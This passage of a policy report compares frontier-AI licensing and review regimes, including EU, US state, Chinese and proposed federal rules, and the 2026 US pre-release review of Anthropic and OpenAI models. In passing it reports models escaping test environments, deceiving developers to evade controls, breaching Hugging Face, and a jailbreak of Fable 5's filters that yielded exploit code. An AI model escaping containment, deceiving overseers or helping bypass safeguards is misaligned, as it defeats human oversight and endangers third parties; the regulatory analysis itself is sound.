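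Open-weight models leave no such opportunity, because nobody has to report changes to a downloaded copy. Tests before publication would have to cover changes that a competent stranger could make, and the regulator should give little weight to safeguards that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove.

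## Laws and bills compared: who must approve a model, and when

Most laws and bills on frontier AI now have similar requirements, such as a safety plan, tests and reports of serious incidents. They differ on who may act on a bad result and whether the developer has to wait for approval. No law in the European Union or the United States makes the developer of a frontier model wait for approval. China's practice comes closest to requiring it. In December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require approval.

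### Notice without permission in Europe

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, 10^25 FLOP, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must also test the model, including with attacks like those a hostile user would make, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that fills in the Act's details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, assesses each model against that standard, and promises to go ahead only if the model meets it. It normally sends a report to the Commission's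 AI Office by the day the model goes on the market, so if an official finds the standard too lax, people will probably already be using the model.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

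The Act therefore combines three of the duties on the ladder (notification, compulsory testing and a halt power) and stops short of a licence.

### Plans and reports in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Illinois adds an outside audit to these requirements.

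The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends letting companies write their own plans as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A company can revise its plan as soon as a better test appears, and legislators don't have to guess which test will matter. But the company also decides how demanding its plan is. A state can fine a developer for breaking its plan, but has much less basis for acting if the plan was weak from the start.

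The definition of an incident limits what the states will learn. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the state laws generally count an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. A developer might therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights, the event that licensing supporters fear most, until it caused harm.

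### China's filing duty

China's rules are stricter in practice than on paper. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The general rules on filing algorithms give a provider ten working days after launch to file, which would make this a registration duty.

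In practice, the regulator expects a company to complete the process before releasing a new model to the public. The company sends its own assessment to a provincial office, which runs further tests and passes the application to Beijing. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the public only at the end of August 2023, when the first group of companies got clearance. This "filing" is a licence under the silence test, because the service cannot open if the office never answers.

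China's filing requirement mainly controls what a chatbot may say. Under an official technical standard of February 2024, companies were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model declined at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Most of the risks listed in the standard concerned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. The requirement also covers only services for the public in mainland China, so a company may train a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without filing.

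The Chinese system shows that an approval office can handle many applications. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, or about 19 a month since the first group. Epoch AI's forecast implies fewer than six new models a month above 10^26 FLOP before 2030. But a list of questions takes far less time to run than a test like Zero Energy, and officials can reuse it for every applicant.

### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

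The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. One clause of the July text is worded like a licence but creates only a duty to register. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the clause gives the official who receives it no power to reject it. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

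The bill also covers incidents that the state laws do not cover. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had happened. If the rule had applied to the breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI had recognised it as a loss of control on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July, nine days after the breach ended.

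The bill would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier with a government licence. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were good enough. The company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. The company could release new models throughout. The bill sets a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to answer the verifier, but no specific fine for answering and then ignoring the advice.

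The verifier would have to apply an unusual standard. Precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This addresses a common complaint that AI testing counts only harms. However, because the standard compares total benefit with total risk, it can excuse a developer from a precaution that is plainly worth taking. In the invented example used earlier, a $200 million precaution would cut a model's expected harm from $500 million to $50 million. The model would pass without that precaution if its expected benefits were $600 million.

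The bill's real force is in its emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the steps:

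1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent.
2. To go further, the Secretary must make a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a fresh finding.
3. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

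A provisional order followed directly by a final one could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any "foreseeable and material" risk of such a disaster. A Secretary could argue that a model which might help to cause a disaster next year already presents a risk today. A developer's lawyers would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court would probably have some sympathy with them. The broad reading would give the Secretary something close to a general veto over frontier models, while the narrow one would limit the power to something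 like an emergency.

The July version was also meant to replace state rules, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had judged the June draft the best federal framework yet, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

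Another, less noticed clause of the July bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The administration, which can now get companies to wait just by asking, would then have to put its reasons in writing and defend them before a judge.

### Compulsory testing by the government

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing framework in 2023, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 is narrower. Under the bill, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme and handing over the model's weights, code and training data on request. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly in testing would still meet the requirement. The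 department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill of July 2026, would add only a power to order a halt and would still let the developer decide whether to release a model.

The SAFE AI Act goes much further than either. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline in November and a discussion draft in December 2026. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

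Rep. Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself", pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies (Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said, more mildly, that she wanted companies to show they had "done their homework". She also wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

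The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, a power that no earlier federal bill included. CAISI could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into new models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A developer that stayed within the limits would not need anyone's approval. Limits on computing power would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because officials can count chips, whereas the best models already get full marks on some tests, which therefore can't measure further gains.

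Most of the draft's measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If the training compute of leading models keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest training run will use roughly eleven times as much compute by then. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Some delay seems hard to avoid, because the government would first have to write the standards and hire the evaluators.

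Hashim and colleagues describe only one of these bills, Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December and described it as "commonsense regulations" in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had argued that Congress was repeating the mistake it made with social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves. At that time, he found the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies especially promising (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill relies on private verifiers for the assessments, whereas the SAFE AI draft places government staff on site.

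Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI draft as the strongest of the three, even though it has no formal licence. It would require a test before internal use, so it could address dangers that arise before a model is released. The MONITOR Act would require approval only for release, so it would not have covered OpenAI's prototype.

### What the developers propose

OpenAI and Anthropic each published or circulated a plan in 2026, and neither plan includes a licence. OpenAI's June blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it once a deadline had passed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

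The deadline protects developers from delays at an understaffed office, but the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that the requirement would not have real force until CAISI had enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories and the government might assess them faster and more independently. It is also concerned that OpenAI accepts that developers should be liable for severe harm without a blanket exemption, but states this only as a principle, without the legal standard needed to make it work.

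OpenAI went a little further in September, when one of its top executives endorsed a plan for mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An audit still leaves the company to decide whether to release a model.

Anthropic's draft bill has been received much less favourably. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the scale set in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators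 if the payment did not depend on the results.

The procedure is very different from the FRONTIER Act's. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order instead of issuing one itself. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since the department would have to prove it to win. The lack of deference is the more serious obstacle, because a judge with no technical staff would have to settle a dispute between experts about what a model can do, and the model could stay in use until the judge decided.

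Critics also attacked the evaluators' independence, since evaluators could certify themselves and the government could not set standards for them. Bullock expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

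Anthropic told Politico that the draft was a legal version of the Advanced AI Framework it had promoted since June, and called its proposals "sensible policies". Hashim grants that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, because it has good provisions on company security and deals with models that escape containment and with automated AI research.

The court procedure is also more defensible than its critics allow. The administration had restricted Anthropic's most capable models in June without a statute or a hearing. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want a court to rule before the Secretary of Commerce can act against it, and its competitors might too under a later president. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. But a bill can guard against abuse without making the government wait for a court. Under the July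 FRONTIER Act, the order takes effect first, and the Secretary must then defend it.

The draft's override of state laws is not necessarily a reversal for Anthropic. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt", according to Biometric Update. That proposal included no federal rules to replace the state ones, whereas the draft does. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

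### Which of them are licences

The table compares the main regimes. Any bill in it that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Needed to proceed | Blocking power and penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Developer; the Commission may also test | Notice to the Commission | Commission can have a model withdrawn; fines up to 3% of turnover | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
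| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frontier models; more duties for large developers | Developer; Illinois adds an outside audit | Published report and safety plan | No halt power; fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | Enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Company, then provincial office | In practice, an accepted filing | Regulator can keep a service closed or suspend it | In force since August 2023 |
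| Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Participation in testing | No pass mark; at least $1 million a day for deploying without taking part | Introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Over 10^26 operations; more duties for large developers | Developer; private verifier for the largest | Published report; large developers also file a statement | Halt orders of 45 and 90 days; up to $10 million a day for defying one | Introduced July 2026, since revised |
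| SAFE AI Act | Release or internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | A test, and compliance with federal standards | Commerce can block a release; civil penalties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Private verifiers | Government approval | Regulator can refuse approval | Introduced December 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release | CAISI | A test, or the end of a waiting period | No power to block; liability for severe harm | Company proposal, June 2026 |
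| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation | Private evaluators | No approval | Court order at the government's request | Leaked October 2026 |

The differences matter most when officials suspect a model is dangerous but have no proof. Suppose a developer finishes a hosted model on 1 March, and a government scientist thinks it could shut down hospital networks but needs a month to demonstrate it. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay off the market during that month, and the burden of proof would be on the developer. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model on 1 March. The Secretary of Commerce could then stop it with a provisional order if the suspicion was strong enough for a preliminary determination, and would have 45 days to complete the case. Under Anthropic's draft, customers could use the model while the scientist gathered evidence and the court considered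 it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the scientist would have until the deadline to demonstrate the danger, but CAISI could not stop the release even with proof.

If the developer instead publishes the weights on 1 March, no later order can undo the release. Of the federal bills, only the MONITOR Act clearly requires the developer to hold the model back until officials are satisfied.

The SAFE AI draft is the hardest to classify. Its power to block a release is a veto, because the Secretary must act to stop the release. Its compulsory test could still amount to a licence. If a developer may not release or use a model until the evaluators have tested it, a delay in testing holds the model back just as an unanswered licence application would. If the developer may go ahead after a fixed period, the government has only a veto. The same question arises under the Risk Evaluation Act, where it matters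 whether a developer waiting in a long queue for the Energy Department's tests counts as taking part. To make testing compulsory without creating a licence, a legislature therefore has to set a deadline for the evaluators.

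## The American pre-release review of 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills, but since June 2026 the Trump administration has reviewed some frontier models before their general release. It has used an export-control letter, private requests to companies and a framework it refuses to publish.

### A withheld model and an executive order

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking, but let only selected organisations use it, including big technology companies and banks. By 2 June it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

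The model changed minds in the White House. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that an administration that had set out to free AI from government constraints was preparing to become a gatekeeper. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR Group compared that draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June and found that the main change was to give the government a new model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because the two documents were practically the same.

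Under Executive Order 14409, the government has 30 days with a model that the NSA has designated before the model is released to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the White House set no limit on how long the partners may have the model before its public release. A model could therefore stay off the open market for much longer than 30 days.

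The order's disclaimer of any compulsory licence applies only to its section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The restriction on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger filters against hacking. The US and UK governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

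At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. BIS, the department's export-control office, gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to a court brief by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

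The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor.

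Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones and a Chinese one, could write the same exploit code. It added that CAISI had tested the filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim about rival models. If the claim is right, the restriction kept very little from attackers.

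The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Commerce dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own post lists four commitments. The company will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing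 power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic already did some of this, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by forcing the shutdown.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress quotes Sam Altman's announcement, which began "Bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but was holding back at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government published no order, and the framework it was supposed to use to review models did not exist yet.

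While officials were deciding which customers could use the filtered model, the review also missed the danger from the unfiltered models OpenAI was running in its own tests. On the same day, 8 July, GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's prototype reached the public internet and went on to breach Hugging Face.

### The framework and the auditors

A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the final version only to participating companies.

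Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan exempts open models, but The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the same day that officials were considering including them. Such an exemption is hard to reconcile with the case for review before release, which is strongest for open models because nobody can recall their weights once they are published.

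Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure, but it supplied an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI companies which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the latest from 17 September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Whether developers can share them matters to Britain's AISI, which can test only the models that developers give it.

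The administration has been more open about a separate accord on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

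On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as they did in July. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

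Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and meet the deadline for hiring one before the auditor had examined anything.

### Consent or cooperation

The table applies the silence test for a licence to each episode.

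| Episode | Did the government legally require the company to wait? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | No | Anthropic restricted it by choice |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | Yes, before serving any foreign national | Anthropic shut both down for everyone |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July | No public order did | OpenAI waited for clearance |
| External auditors, by 31 December | No | Six companies promised to hire them |

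The United States therefore licensed access to frontier models for 18 days in June, but only to two models from one company, and only after their release. The dispute is about the period since then.

Critics in both political camps think companies now wait for consent. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and acted accordingly. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The law firm HSF Kramer tells businesses that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary framework.

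The administration's supporters can answer that the scheme is voluntary cooperation on cyber security, as the order says. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview before any official asked it to, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Giving defenders a head start is also normal practice in computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes a scheme that stops short of formal licensing, and raises the concern that it may leave gaps because developers can decline to take part.

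The critics have the stronger case on GPT-5.6. Altman said publicly that OpenAI wanted an open launch but was holding off because of the government's request, and the broad launch followed official clearance. The evidence for the months since August is weaker. The emails in the index are about partners' early access, which the order says the government and developers will arrange together. They do not show that officials also decide when the public gets a model. The best evidence that compliance is voluntary would be a developer that refused a request, released its model and suffered no reprisal.

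### What an export-control letter can reach

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. They treat handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". BIS can notify a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. The government has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal analysis site.

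In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal basis for the June letter plausible, but distinguished between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

The weights fit best because they are the technology itself, although the administration had repealed the rule that put them on the control list. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would affect only the company's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed to repair the filters.

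A more inventive theory is that the rules cover the model's outputs. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and attack code written by a model might qualify. That would justify blocking certain answers, but to justify cutting off the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

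Access is the weakest legal basis for export controls, yet it is what the government restricted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received any technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, and it classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model by distillation. The essay answers that engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

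The provisions Commerce cited also fit the letter poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better but still requires something that counts as an export.

Legion LegalTech, a software company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the court to cancel. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way.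 That is sensible advice for each company, but if they all follow it, the courts may never decide how far the government's power extends.

### Acting without Congress

A president can ask companies to cooperate voluntarily without a statute. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made approval compulsory without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The order invoked no such statute, and the government's index does not identify one either. The record it lists as covering the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order from May, and an executive order generally cannot give officials powers over private companies that Congress has not granted.

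The June letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though Commerce stretched the law, which Congress wrote for sales abroad. The act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency in court. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

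### Release bans and free speech

A prior restraint is an official act that stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow one. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models as speech. EFF, a digital-rights group, fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. EFF thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional problem.

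In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) looked for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think that restricting either open release or customers' access to a hosted model would be an administrative prior restraint. If they are right, hosted models would be the hardest for the government to restrict, because export law is also poorly suited to controlling access.

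The government's best reply is that it restricts what a model does, not the ideas it conveys. Code that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not anyone reads it, and courts have been more willing to uphold rules aimed at a program's function. But this argument applies only to the attack code, and the June letter also stopped the same model from drafting a contract or explaining a poem.

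Even if models count as speech, some advance review might still be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before they were shown. It held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either approve a film or go to court to block it, that the court must rule promptly, and that the censor must bear the burden of proof. A licensing system that treats a regulator's silence as refusal would fail that test. If courts applied the test to AI, a statute such as the MONITOR Act would need a deadline for the regulator, which would make the review more like a veto than a licence.

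Calling the review "voluntary" does not make it constitutional either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. A developer could argue that a request to delay a model, made two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's, is coercive in the same way. The developer would still have to show that the request carried a threat.

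### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

The first argument for what the administration did is that the problem developed faster than Congress acted. Mythos Preview arrived in April, and eight months later Congress has still not passed a law. If the Amazon bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed, waiting for a hearing would have left a powerful hacking tool available worldwide. Even the Center for American Progress, one of the scheme's harshest critics, accepts that another administration might have done much the same to Anthropic's models, and that the president may need a clear, temporary power to restrict a model.

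Urgency can justify a quick first decision, but it doesn't explain why the rules were still secret months later. The White House has defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document is still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The executive order classifies only the benchmarking process. In August The Next Web reported that the framework was not classified, yet in October the government withheld it partly on national-security grounds. The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists, but that argument doesn't cover the criteria for choosing them.

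Secret criteria make it impossible to tell a security decision from a political one. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models, and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". When Commerce restricted Fable 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. It also held back GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not its only target, but OpenAI's partners kept their access throughout, while Anthropic's customers lost theirs overnight. A difference in how dangerous the models were might explain the unequal treatment, as might a grudge against Anthropic.

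The Center for American Progress gives two examples of how a president could abuse the system. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. Or they could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but under the present rules the public might never learn of such abuse.

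Secrecy also favours large companies even when there is no corrupt intent. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only large developers have read the framework and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Critics ask for publication more often than any other safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump in September to release the framework. Published criteria would need to set how serious a problem must be before the government acts, and Anthropic has proposed a scale that could serve for jailbreaks. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker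 models could do the same things. A developer should not write the scale that officials apply to it, but officials could start from this one.

Critics also want proportionate remedies. Rasser (2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*) objects that the government has only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. With more options, officials might have given Anthropic a few days to block Amazon's technique, or restricted only hacking-related requests, before cutting off every foreign user.

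Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure of any restriction, court review and possibly a power for Congress to override the restriction.

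Court review would have to be fast to be useful. Legion sued 11 days after the letter, and the restriction ended seven days later. A deadline for the government would help more in a case like GPT-5.6, where there was no order to challenge. If a request to delay a launch lapsed after 30 days unless officials gave written reasons, a developer would at least know when it could stop waiting.

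## Customer checks by compute providers

Anthropic shut down two models for everyone in June 2026 because it could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign. Compute providers can know just as little about the people who rent their chips. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would require them to identify customers and their owners, keep records, and report suspicious or high-risk use. Licensing training runs requires a duty like this, because officials may otherwise never learn of a run that the developer did not declare.

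### The duty that banks have

A US bank must identify its customers. If a customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then rates each customer's risk, checks riskier customers more closely, watches accounts for unusual patterns, and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that enforces the rules.

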